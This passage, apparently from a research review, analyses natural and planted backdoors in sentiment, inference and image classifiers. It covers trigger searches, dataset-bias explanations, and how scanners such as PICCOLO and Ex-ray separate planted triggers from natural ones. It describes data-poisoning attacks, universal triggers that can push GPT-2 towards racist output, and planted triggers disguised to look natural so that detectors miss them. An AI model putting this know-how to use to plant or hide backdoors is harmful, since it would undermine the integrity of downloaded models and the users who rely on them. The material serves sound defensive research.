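A trigger search can identify words that work as triggers, but not why they work. Tao and colleagues think that natural backdoors come mainly from the composition of the training data. In a sentiment classifier, this would happen when a word unrelated to a film's quality appears mostly in negative training reviews by chance. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the labels, so the classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of a negative review. It would do so in every context, even amid strong praise, and would give the word so much weight that inserting it once outweighs the rest of the review.

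A word can be unevenly distributed across the labels without the classifier using it, and a classifier can use a word a little without one insertion changing many predictions. The word's uneven distribution, the classifier's use of it, and the effect of inserting it therefore each need separate evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose half of all training reviews are negative, and a neutral word appears in 40 of them, 36 negative and 4 positive. The odds that a review with this word is negative are then 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is about 2.2. A word uncorrelated with the label would have log-odds of zero.

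A word can also look one-sided by chance. To check for this, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word and the label were unrelated. In the example, p̂ is 0.9, p₀ is 0.5 and the standard error in the denominator is about 0.079, so the word lies about 5 standard errors from an even split. An unrelated word would do this about once in 11 million cases.

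The threshold has to be high because the test covers the whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they divided their accepted error rate of 1% by 28,000. To qualify, a word's share must be almost 5 standard errors from the expected share, and the invented word only just meets this threshold.

The statistic measures how certain the correlation is, but not how strong. A common word that appears 10,000 times, with 53% of its appearances in negative reviews, has a z of 6, higher than the invented word's. The common word's log-odds are only 0.12, so it is almost useless for predicting the label.

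Even log-odds of 2.2 would not make the invented word a strong trigger if the classifier just added up evidence. A review to which the classifier assigns a 99% probability of being positive has log-odds of 4.6. Subtracting 2.2 leaves 2.4, which is still a 92% probability. The word would flip only reviews that started below 90%. "Tomatoes" probably flips at least 70% of positive reviews, so unless most of them started below 90%, the classifier must give the word far more weight than counts like these would justify. Dataset bias could still explain which word the classifier responds to, but the strength of the response needs a further explanation.

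### When a correlation is a bias

Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, so they count any such correlation as spurious. "Amazing" is more common in favourable reviews, but it also appears in sarcasm, in negations and in remarks about something other than the film, and a competent reader takes this into account. They call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any single word.

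They accept that a classifier built only to label reviews accurately is right to use "amazing". But by their standard every ordinary collection of reviews is biased, so saying that "dataset bias" causes triggers would mean little more than that the classifier learned from words. The claim is more interesting for words like "tomatoes", which even a lenient reader would not count as evidence of sentiment.

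Gardner and colleagues also give a simple model of how such correlations arise. In it, a collector draws reviews from a balanced source but discards a share r of the positive reviews that contain a certain word. Among the remaining reviews with that word, the negative share is 1/(2 − r). The invented word's share of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 0.89. They use the model to describe the result of many different human habits, not a procedure that anyone actually follows.

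In this model, collecting more data from the same source doesn't reduce the bias. The expected share stays at 1/(2 − r), and a larger sample only makes the correlation more certain. Tao and colleagues suggest that making the dataset more diverse, for example by adding a much larger set of unlabelled data, might reduce natural backdoors. Gardner and colleagues' argument implies that the added data would help only if it made the dataset more diverse as well as larger.

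Chance correlations matter more for trigger words, which are often rare. The words of "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times each in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With two equal classes, a word that appears n times and always with the same label has a z of √n, so a word that appears 14 times can reach at most 3.7. The strict test can't flag any word that appears fewer than 25 times, so it could miss every word in a trigger even if they all lean heavily towards one label.

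There are probably many such words. A word unrelated to sentiment that appears 14 times has about a 0.6% chance of having at least 12 of those appearances in negative reviews. Among 5,000 words of that frequency, one would expect about 30 to do so. A trigger search of the whole vocabulary could easily find them, if the classifier has learned them. More data would gradually remove these accidental correlations.

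### Whether classifiers use the correlations

Gardner and colleagues tested this on two classifiers from the TextAttack collection, which also supplied the text models for the main study. One was an ALBERT model fine-tuned on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), whose sentence pairs are labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They then gave the model each word alone, with no other text in either sentence, and recorded the probability of the label.

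The high-z words raised the average probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the increase for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think the smaller dataset explains the smaller effect. They also warn that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how the model treats the word in a full sentence.

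The classifiers pick up the correlations, but these shift predictions by 8 to 15 points on an almost empty input, which would not overturn a confident prediction. Many high-z words are common words that correlate slightly with a label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" with entailment, so large effects would be surprising.

In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) reworded 1% of the training texts, without changing any labels, so that certain words appeared more often with the target label. They report that BERT, trained on the resulting dataset, learned these words as signs of the target label, and that the attack was more effective than earlier ones meant to be inconspicuous. A word's correlation with a label can therefore produce a trigger in a text classifier. But these correlations were planted, and the attack usually puts several such words into a text, so the result doesn't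 show that one accidental correlation is enough.

### Triggers and known biases in SNLI

The best evidence that natural triggers follow correlations in the data comes from SNLI. The dataset's creators asked paid writers to read a photo caption and write one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Other researchers had already found that the writers' word choices predicted many of the labels. Wallace and colleagues found their triggers without looking at these correlations, then checked whether the triggers were the same words that predicted the labels.

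They ranked every word in the second sentences by its pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word)·p(label)) ].

This measure is zero if a word and a label are unrelated and grows as they appear together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", the strongest trigger found for contradiction, scored higher than any other word for that label.

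All ten of the listed contradiction triggers were above the 97th percentile. They include "sleeping", "cats", "aliens" and "zombies", presumably because someone who needs a false sentence about a photo of people outdoors will often say that the people are asleep or replace them with something absurd. Eight of the ten neutral triggers were above the 98th percentile. Only five of the ten entailment triggers were above the 95th, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd. If triggers were unrelated to these correlations, we would expect only one or two of the 30 to be above the 95th percentile, but 23 were.

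The entailment triggers match the data worst, and they are also the ones that hardly work. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognise entailment by a different bias, the number of words the two sentences share. No universal trigger can exploit this bias, because a fixed word cannot increase the overlap for every pair, so a dataset can have a strong bias without giving an attacker a trigger word.

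The low rankings of some rare words may also be misleading. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to each count before computing the PMI so that words appearing only once or twice would not dominate the list. A word that appears three times, always in contradictions, has adjusted counts of 103, 100 and 100. Its share of contradictions is then 34% instead of 100%, close to the 33% for an unrelated word. Adding 100 is sensible for finding the main biases, but it hides the kind of accidental correlation that a rare trigger might depend on.

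Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, which is more convincing. They took the words with the highest PMI for contradiction and inserted them into entailment pairs, without a gradient search. The model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "No" can change the meaning of a sentence, so some of the errors it caused may be reasonable. But "tv" and "naked" do not negate anything, and their effect could be predicted from word counts alone.

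### Where word counts explain less

The same analysis gave a different result for question answering, where each trigger surrounds the target answer with other words. Wallace and colleagues counted the words that appear within four positions of the correct answers in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. "Because" was the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions, and the trigger for those questions included it. But the trigger for "who" questions included "how", which never appeared just before an answer to such a question.

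They then built triggers from the ten most strongly associated words, tried 20 random combinations for each type of question and kept the best. The table shows how often one model chose the target answer.

| Question type | Answer alone | Answer with associated words | Trigger found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
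| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

The associated words helped noticeably only for "who" questions. Wallace and colleagues conclude that simple word associations cannot fully explain these triggers.

A more general shortcut explains some of the rest. With each question cut down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" still succeeded 100% of the time, and the trigger for "why" 96%. The model evidently selects text of the right type, such as a name for "who", and the trigger supplies it. It may well have learned this shortcut from the training data, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer. Counts of single words can't reveal such a shortcut, so a poor match with those counts doesn't rule out the training data as the cause.

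Sentiment classification is probably closer to SNLI than to question answering, since both tasks assign one of a few labels to the whole input. But Wallace and colleagues did not compare their sentiment triggers with word counts, so there is no equivalent result for the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes".

### The source of "tomatoes"

Tao and colleagues do not trace "tomatoes" to any training reviews. Neither version of their study reports how many IMDB training reviews contain the word or how those reviews are labelled, and all their experiments on causes use images. Reviewers may use the word mainly when they mention the website Rotten Tomatoes, where it follows "rotten", or when they complain that a film did not deserve its score there. Either habit could link the word to negative reviews. Counting the positive and negative training reviews that contain it would show whether it is more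 common in negative ones.

A count could only show a correlation. To test for a cause, someone would have to remove the training reviews that contain "tomatoes", fine-tune the same starting model again and insert the word into the test reviews as before. Removing an equal number of random reviews would serve as the control, and repeating both versions several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The test would need to measure the flip rate of "tomatoes" itself, because a new trigger search might find another word.

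The removed reviews would be the likely cause of the trigger if the word stopped working as one after retraining. If it still worked, the cause could still be data, in this case the books and Wikipedia articles used for pre-training. "Tomatoes" already has an embedding before fine-tuning, which changes the embeddings of rare words very little. That embedding might be close to those of "rotten" or of words for throwing things at performers, and fine-tuning might then lead the model to associate that whole region of the embedding space with negative sentiment.

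Editing the reviews instead of removing them can leave the correlations in place. Gardner and colleagues examined IMDB reviews that people had edited slightly to switch the label from positive to negative or the reverse. Word-label correlations looked much the same in the edited reviews as in the originals. This makes sense because someone who makes a review negative by replacing "superb" with "awful" has put another negative word in a negative review. Almost all the correlations disappeared in an edited set of yes-or-no questions. In that set, when a typical word appeared in an edited question, the answer had changed only 43% of the time. Gardner and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, edits remove the bias if they change the label half the time.

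SNLI offers indirect evidence that weaker correlations lead to better models. Gardner and colleagues repeated their word counts on examples that an earlier method had classified as ambiguous, and found far fewer correlated words than in a random sample of the same size. Earlier work showed that models trained on the ambiguous examples do better on new kinds of text. This fits the dataset explanation, but the ambiguous examples differ from the others in more than their word counts, and Gardner and colleagues did not search the resulting models for triggers.

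### Triggers that work on several text models

If the training data determine the triggers, a trigger found on one model should also work on others trained on the same data. Wallace and colleagues found their SNLI triggers using two models and tried them on a third that computes word vectors differently. On entailment pairs, the five triggers lowered the third model's accuracy by an average of 90 percentage points, slightly more than on the two models used for the search.

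Transfer was much less reliable in question answering. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model used to find it, but only 4.2% to 21.9% of the time on three others. Removing words from a trigger sometimes made it work better on other models. On one of them, a shortened "why" trigger succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the full version. The full triggers evidently contained words that were useful only against the original model.

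So triggers transferred almost perfectly on the task where word counts explain them well, but unevenly on the task where word counts explain them poorly. One would expect this if correlations in the data produce the transferable triggers and quirks of a particular model produce the rest. But the comparison covers only two tasks, which differ in many other ways.

Sentiment seems to lie in between, since Song and colleagues' triggers for an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy much more on negative sentences than on positive ones. In text generation, Wallace and colleagues' trigger for the smallest GPT-2 model produced explicitly racist output in 58% of samples from the next larger version, almost as often as from the smallest, but the two models share a design and training data.

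Transfer between models is limited evidence for the dataset explanation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer between image networks, and attributed this to the geometry of the decision boundaries. Their networks were trained on the same data, so the dataset could also explain the result. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), which studies triggers for GPT-2, describes the reasons for transfer as an open problem.

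The evidence lacks a comparison between models with the same design but different training data. If a trigger found on a BERT model trained on IMDB worked just as well on a BERT model trained on unrelated product reviews, the IMDB reviews could hardly be the cause. Wallace and colleagues attacked only models that shared a dataset and left cross-dataset triggers to future work.

### Experiments on image classifiers

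Tao and colleagues' direct evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They used eight downloaded classifiers and two kinds of trigger. One kind was a patch, and the other was a feature-space trigger, which changes a picture's general look much as a filter does. For each kind, they made one trigger to get every picture classified as class 3 and another to do this only to pictures from class 5. In the dataset's usual numbering, class 3 is cats and class 5 is dogs.

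Tao and colleagues used 100 images to search for triggers that worked on three of the classifiers at once, then tested them on the other five. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, but the feature-space trigger for all classes succeeded only around 50% of the time on three of the five. They compare this with the 10% that random guessing would achieve. Since a tenth of the test pictures already show cats, a 50% success rate means that the classification of about 44% of the other pictures changed, still far more than chance.

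The experiment shows that the eight classifiers share some weaknesses, but it cannot show that they share most of them. The search requires each trigger to work on three different networks, so it favors general triggers and discards those that work on only one. Cats and dogs also look alike, so this pair of classes may be unusually easy to confuse. All eight classifiers came from the same online collection, so they may have had similar training procedures as well as the same data.

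In a second experiment, added in the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the training images. They made a patch trigger for each model, using the same pair of classes, and tested it on all three models.

| Trigger made for | Success on model 0 | Success on model 1 | Success on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
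| Model 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

The three triggers, all made up mainly of blue pixels, succeeded between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time on a different model. Tao and colleagues conclude that models trained on similar datasets develop similar weaknesses.

But the experiment changes the data very little. On average, four fifths of the images in one random 80% selection are also in another, and the rest come from the same source. Tao and colleagues don't name the architecture (the design of the network), and if all three models had the same one, it could be the cause of the shared triggers instead of the data. The result in the table is consistent with both explanations. Training the same network on two selections with no images in common would be a better test, and training it on photographs of the same animals from a different source would be better still.

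### Architecture and training settings

Other results in the main study show that the architecture has considerable influence. Tao and colleagues found triggers on pairs of networks from one family and tried them on other families. Of the four triggers from the VGG family, three worked well on other VGG networks but much worse on other families. The fourth, the patch for a single pair of classes, worked almost everywhere. The DenseNet results were similar.

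Tao and colleagues reasonably think that the patch is "rooted in the dataset". They also say that triggers found on a diverse set of architectures will work on all models, and they take this as further evidence that the dataset is responsible. But all these networks had the same training data, so if the data alone determined the triggers, the other three triggers should have worked across families too.

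The 2024 version adds a comparison with a vision transformer, which processes pieces of an image much as BERT processes words. A trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.4% of the time on that model and 72.4% of the time on ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. Tao and colleagues observed that the transformer's trigger had recognisable features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like a random pattern of pixels.

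This suggests that natural backdoors have at least two sources. One is the data, which contains features of the target class that any good classifier is likely to learn. Another is the network or its training. The random-looking pattern must depend heavily on these, because it worked on one network but rarely on another with the same training data. Among text triggers, "compelling refreshing refreshing" resembles the transformer's trigger, because its words are real evidence for the target label. Dataset bias best explains triggers of this kind, which are also the least surprising.

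Tao and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one of six training settings at a time, and tested the triggers from their first experiment on each retrained model. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original. Smaller batches lowered all the triggers' success rates by around 20%, but the rates stayed at about 50% or higher. The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had little effect. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, noticeably weakened the patch for all classes, and changing the learning-rate schedule weakened the feature-space trigger for all classes.

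They did not report a run with the original settings and a new random start, which would show how much of a drop comes from retraining alone. The settings that made little difference partly make up for this, since those models were also trained from scratch and the triggers still worked well on them. The drop with smaller batches is therefore probably not due to retraining alone. The triggers' survival is consistent with a cause in the data, but the data and the architecture both stayed the same throughout, so either could explain it.

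The types of trigger that fail may also be evidence about the cause. One planted attack, WaNet, slightly warps the lines in a picture, and natural triggers of this type succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average. Tao and colleagues explain that such warping doesn't happen in the real world, so presumably a classifier never learns to associate it with a class. But real photographs also rarely have a faint pattern over the whole picture, so by the same reasoning natural blend triggers should fail, and they usually succeed.

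### Strings that are not in the data

Wallace and colleagues' character triggers are the hardest cases for the dataset explanation. The string "u^{b" is very unlikely to have appeared in any training review, and if it didn't appear, it can't have been more common under one label than another.

A weaker form of the explanation may still hold. Because the classifier builds word vectors from letters, even an unseen string gets a vector, and a few of the millions of possible strings will have vectors close to those of negative words. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* describes something similar in GPT-2. In the model's internal representations, the trigger was closest to the racist text the search had targeted and to other text with a similar meaning. The paper hypothesizes that the model processes the apparent gibberish as if it were a meaningful racist input.

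If this also holds for sentiment classifiers, then the training data determine which direction in the model's representations means "negative", but which odd strings end up far along that direction depends on the network. Making every word appear equally often in positive and negative reviews would then not remove such triggers, because the classifier would still need to represent negative reviews. However, the GPT-2 results are preliminary and concern generated text rather than labels.

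### "Root causes" and "potential causes"

Tao and colleagues became more cautious between the two versions of their study. In the abstract of the 2022 version, they say they study the "root causes" of natural backdoors, but in the 2024 version they say "potential causes". They also changed a heading that called the dataset a root cause to "Impact of Dataset", and they now conclude from the experiment in that section that the dataset is an important factor.

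The paper's list of main findings did not change in the same way. The 2022 version says that natural backdoors are "mainly caused by dataset composition", and the 2024 version says "primarily". Both claims are stronger than the experiments justify, especially since the new comparison with the vision transformer shows that two networks can learn different triggers from the same images. Calling dataset composition "an important factor" is about right for image classifiers. Extending that claim to sentiment classifiers is a plausible guess based mainly on SNLI, where word counts alone were enough to find triggers.

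## Telling natural backdoors from planted ones

Before using a downloaded classifier, a company may run a scanner, a program that looks for signs of tampering. Many scanners search for a short trigger that produces the same label on most inputs, and report a planted backdoor if they find one. This search also finds triggers in clean models, so the report may be wrong. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *EX-RAY* that the difference between planted and natural backdoors matters because it changes what the user should do. Nobody should use a tampered model, but a model with a natural backdoor can still be useful to someone who knows about the weakness.

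*EX-RAY* treats natural triggers as a source of error. A year later, all six of its authors co-wrote the main study, which counts them as discoveries. A trigger found in a clean model is a false alarm for a scanner meant to detect tampering, but a success for one meant to detect weaknesses.

### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In each round, entrants receive a mix of clean models and models with planted backdoors and must tell them apart. The first four rounds used image classifiers.

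In the second round, the models classified artificial traffic signs, some of which differed only in a small symbol at the centre. One clean model had two classes that were both blue octagons. A scanner called ABS found a small trigger that made the model classify one as the other, and the trigger resembled the target sign's symbol. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in this round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

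ABS and a similar scanner, Neural Cleanse, flag a model when they find a small enough trigger, on the assumption that attackers prefer inconspicuous ones. But the planted patches in this round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues raised the size limit to 3,200, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. For the third round, IARPA trained the models on adversarial examples to suppress natural triggers. In the fourth, it supplied fewer clean images. This made false alarms more common, because it is easy to find a patch that works on a handful of images but on few others.

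### PICCOLO's rule for sentiment models

Rounds 5 and 6 used sentiment classifiers. Liu and colleagues, who built PICCOLO for the text rounds, observe that a search can easily find a sequence of words that flips the classification of every sample text, even in a clean model. PICCOLO therefore doesn't report a model as backdoored just because a long trigger works.

PICCOLO takes the most likely trigger words from its search, 20 for a DistilBERT model or 40 for a GPT model, and tries them singly and in pairs. If any word or pair succeeds on more than 90% of the sample texts, it reports the model as backdoored. Otherwise, it runs the word discriminativity analysis, which scores each word, and reports the model if any score exceeds 170.

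To compute the score, PICCOLO trains a linear classifier to predict from the summary vector whether a text contains the word. The weights of this classifier, θ, show how the transformer records the word's presence. A second list of numbers, I, measures how much each entry of the summary vector can change the output for the target label. The score is the product θ·I, which is large if the word mainly raises entries that matter to the decision. Because the numbers in I have no sign, a word that raises an important entry gets a high score even if the increase lowers the output for the target label.

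The second step is useful when the search recovers only part of a trigger. In one model with the planted trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", no single word or pair had a high success rate, but "belief" scored 193. The highest score in a clean comparison model was 119. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 170 by experiment. Without the second step, PICCOLO's accuracy on the round 6 test models fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

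Across all the models tested from the two rounds, PICCOLO wrongly flagged 104 of 1,149 clean models (9%) as backdoored and missed 170 of 1,346 models with planted backdoors (13%). The false-alarm rate was similar for DistilBERT, BERT and GPT. A model can exceed the score threshold without having an effective trigger, so this rate is not an estimate of how many clean models have natural backdoors.

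A 9% false-alarm rate is tolerable in a competition where half the models have planted backdoors, but less so for ordinary downloads. If 100 of 10,000 downloadable models had planted backdoors, then at the rates above PICCOLO would flag about 87 of them and about 900 clean models. Only about one in 11 flagged models would have a planted backdoor.

The rule can also pass a clean model that has a strong natural trigger. If "tomatoes" is the one-word trigger that reached 84.78% on the ALBERT model, it misses the first step's 90% threshold. The four-word triggers for Rotten Tomatoes succeeded more than 94% of the time, but PICCOLO tests only single words and pairs. Tao and colleagues do not report the scores that would decide the second step. A model could therefore be correctly labeled "clean" because no one planted a backdoor, even though an attacker could still control its answers.

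### Using the loss, or a second model

DBS, the other text search in the main study, counts a trigger as planted only if its loss is below a set bound. A trigger that fails on a fifth of the inputs can easily have a loss above that bound. This may be why DBS flagged almost no clean models as backdoored in tests by Shen and colleagues, even though Tao and colleagues used it to find ten-word triggers in clean film-review models. The two studies also used different models, and Shen and colleagues used a second, clean classifier in their sentiment tests.

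PICCOLO's search also has an optional term that penalises any trigger that works on a clean model trained on the same dataset. This is one of the better tests in principle, because a planted trigger like "cf" should work only on the poisoned model, while natural triggers often transfer. However, the user needs a second model known to be clean, and a natural trigger specific to one network would look planted.

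### Ex-ray and the features of the target class

Ex-ray assumes instead that a natural trigger is made of features that already distinguish the victim class from the target class. It compares a trigger found by another scanner with those features. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) is the published version of the method.

Ex-ray compares two groups of pictures at a late layer of the image network, where each feature map records how strongly some learned pattern is present. It searches for the smallest set of feature maps whose values can be swapped between the groups to make the predicted labels swap too. The result is a mask with one number per feature map. A 1 means swapping the map completely, a 0 means leaving it alone, and numbers in between mean mixing the two values.

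Ex-ray computes a mask M₁ for clean pictures of the victim and target classes, and a mask M₂ for victim pictures without and with the trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, let M₁ be (1, 1, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0) has an overlap of 1.5, which is all of the smaller mask, so it counts as natural. A trigger with the mask (0.1, 0, 1, 1) has an overlap of only 0.1, compared with 2 for the smaller mask, so it counts as planted. Because the search for masks is imprecise, a trigger can also pass as natural if each mask can do the other's job on more than 80% of the pictures.

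The labels have to swap in both directions because a trigger can work by hiding features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. A mask that only copied features from the target to the victim would miss triggers that hide features.

The table compares scanners with and without Ex-ray on models with planted patches, and adds PICCOLO's totals for sentiment models.

| Scanner and models | Clean models wrongly reported | Planted backdoors missed |
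|---|---|---|
| ABS, images, round 2 | 218 of 552 (39%) | 22 of 276 (8%) |
| ABS with Ex-ray, round 2 | 19 of 552 (3%) | 78 of 276 (28%) |
| ABS, images, round 4 | 355 of 504 (70%) | 6 of 143 (4%) |
| ABS with Ex-ray, round 4 | 53 of 504 (11%) | 38 of 143 (27%) |
| Neural Cleanse, images, round 2 | 332 of 552 (60%) | 72 of 252 (29%) |
| Neural Cleanse with Ex-ray, round 2 | 73 of 552 (13%) | 125 of 252 (50%) |
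| PICCOLO, sentiment, rounds 5 and 6 | 104 of 1,149 (9%) | 170 of 1,346 (13%) |

Ex-ray removes most of the false alarms but also mislabels some planted triggers as natural. In round 2, adding it to ABS prevented 199 clean models from being wrongly flagged but caused 56 more planted backdoors to be missed. That trade-off is worthwhile if planted backdoors are rare, but not if missing even one could do serious harm.

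Two failures show the limits of the assumption. In one clean model, the victim and target signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance changed the model's prediction from one to the other. The trigger did not resemble the features that separated them, so Ex-ray classified it as planted. In a model with a planted backdoor, the two signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-ray classified it as natural.

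Both versions of the study test only image models. A text version would probably recognise "compelling refreshing refreshing" as natural, since praise separates positive from negative reviews. "Tomatoes" would be harder to classify because Ex-ray computes the mask for the two classes from a few clean samples, perhaps ten per class, and a rare word is unlikely to appear in any of them. The masks would still overlap if the network handles "tomatoes" through the same internal features as ordinary criticism, but if it uses separate features, Ex-ray would wrongly report tampering.

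### Natural backdoors that scanners miss

Tao and colleagues ran three existing image scanners on the downloaded clean models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65, while the researchers' own search found 315. They conclude that scanners designed for planted backdoors cover natural ones poorly.

The totals exaggerate the difference in detection ability, because the three scanners found only patches, while the 315 also include filters, blended patterns and other triggers that those scanners were not designed to find. A fairer comparison would count only patches, using the same models and target labels. The broader conclusion still holds, because a user who scans a clean model only for patches learns little about whether filters could exploit it.

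The result doesn't apply to text. Tao and colleagues found their text triggers with PICCOLO and DBS, both designed for planted backdoors, so existing searches could already find natural triggers in text. The decision rule applied after the search, or the limit on the loss, keeps PICCOLO and DBS from flagging clean models as backdoored.

### Filters for suspicious inputs

Another kind of defence inspects each input as it arrives and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger. STRIP does this for images by blending the input with many clean pictures and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one label and grows as the probability spreads over more labels. An ordinary picture of a cat loses its label when mixed with other pictures, so its entropy is high. STRIP rejects inputs with low entropy, on the assumption that a trigger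 forces the target label in every blend.

In 2022, Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on 20 clean ImageNet models, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean pictures. They counted a model as protected if fewer than 20% of the pictures with a natural trigger got through. STRIP protected 3 of the 20 models against patches that work on every class (4 in their 2024 version), one against patches for a single pair of classes, and none against feature-space triggers, which change the look of the whole picture.

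They explain that a natural trigger uses features the model learned from ordinary pictures. When the picture is blended with another, these features mix with similar ones in the other picture, and the trigger no longer controls the label. A planted patch is unlike anything in the data, so nothing in the other picture interferes with it. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that training made the planted trigger much stronger than necessary, so it still works at reduced contrast. Measuring how each kind of trigger weakens as it fades would help distinguish the two explanations.

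A text version of STRIP could replace some of a review's words with words from other reviews. An inserted trigger word would either stay whole or disappear, instead of fading. If "tomatoes" stayed in every altered copy and the model kept predicting "negative", STRIP's assumption would hold for a natural trigger. So the failure on images doesn't show that a text version would fail.

Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed Activation Clustering in 2018 to find poisoned examples in training data. It sorts all the examples with one label into two groups by the values they produce in the network's last hidden layer. The assumption is that the network assigns the label to poisoned examples for a different reason than to genuine ones, so the poisoned examples will form a separate group. Since clean training data contain no poisoned examples, Tao and colleagues instead tried the method on inputs carrying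 natural triggers, and report that it could not detect them. One would expect this if the triggers produce the same internal features as genuine members of the target class.

Some text filters don't depend on how the classifier responds. Liu and colleagues describe Onion, which removes one word at a time and uses a language model to check whether the sentence becomes more fluent. Onion should flag a stray "tomatoes" at the end of a sentence whether or not anyone planted it. It would work less well on the fluent triggers that Song and colleagues searched for.

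### Slurs that nobody planted

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, look for triggers in the training texts instead of the finished model. They argue that a planted trigger has to appear in many training examples for the model to learn it. Their method lists the words, phrases, sentence structures and styles that appear in more than a set share of the texts. This list includes harmless items such as "the", so the method inserts each item into texts that lack it and measures how often the model gives a particular label. If the rate is high enough, the method removes every training text containing the item and retrains the model.

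Across three datasets and four kinds of attack, the method cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than eight and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.85%. But on a dataset of hate speech and offensive language, it also flagged slurs that nobody had planted.

Reporting this as tampering is an error. Slurs are common in hateful posts, and a classifier trained on such posts will naturally learn the connection. But the method's second test correctly shows that adding the slur makes the model give most texts the same label. A moderator would want to know this because it also affects posts that contain the slur but are not abusive.

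The finding is incomplete because the method doesn't check whether adding the slur also changes the correct label. Someone would still have to read a sample of the altered posts. Deleting every training text that contains the slur is a poor response to a natural correlation, since it removes the examples from which the model could learn to tell abusive uses from others.

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example which suggests that a model can have both planted and natural weaknesses. The backdoored model detects toxic comments, and its planted trigger is the word "sudo". Even without "sudo", it labels as toxic a message in which the writer comes out as gay. The message contains no abuse, so "gay" may be acting as a natural trigger, although one message is not enough to establish that.

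Looking for frequent words can miss rare triggers. A frequency threshold high enough to keep the list manageable would probably exclude the words in "zoning tapping fiennes", even though that trigger works.

### Newer scanners for language models

Some recent scanners do not reconstruct the trigger. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) criticises earlier methods, including PICCOLO, because they depend on reconstructing triggers or internal features. This makes them sensitive to the network's design and the task, so a threshold such as PICCOLO's 170 may not work for another kind of model.

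CLIBE is designed for dynamic backdoors, in which the trigger is a style or sentence structure instead of a fixed word. It looks for signs of tampering in the model's weights, so it doesn't have to search for a trigger that has no fixed wording. A natural trigger like "tomatoes" is a fixed word, which is outside CLIBE's main purpose. A user worried about both kinds of trigger would also need a separate word search, which produces false alarms.

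### Whether detection is possible without assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues think that backdoor detection needs assumptions. For example, an attacker might add a phrase to some negative reviews, but reviewers could in principle have written the same texts. Any test that uses only the finished dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The same is true of tests on a finished model.

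To do better, a detector has to rely on an assumption about ordinary data or attackers. ABS relies on attackers using small triggers, and Ex-ray relies on planted triggers differing from the target class. Wang and colleagues assume that planted triggers appear often. Khaddaj and colleagues build a detector on the explicit assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. The assumption could fail on hate-speech data if a slur is a stronger feature than the planted trigger.

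In one Ex-ray experiment, Liu and colleagues made planted backdoors more like natural ones by cutting the triggers from a picture of a dog and planting them in models whose target class was "dog". They then checked how well the same triggers worked on clean models.

| Trigger size | Success rate on clean models | Planted backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 100% |
| 120 | 56% | 100% |
| 160 | 63% | 80% |
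| 200 | 70% | 50% |

Ex-ray detected fewer of the planted backdoors the better the trigger worked without tampering. Liu and colleagues reply that the largest trigger is hardly a meaningful attack, because it is almost the same as pasting in a picture of the target class. That is a fair reply if the goal is to detect tampering, since the attacker gained little by it. But it doesn't help users of the clean model, because the same trigger can change that model's answers 70% of the time.

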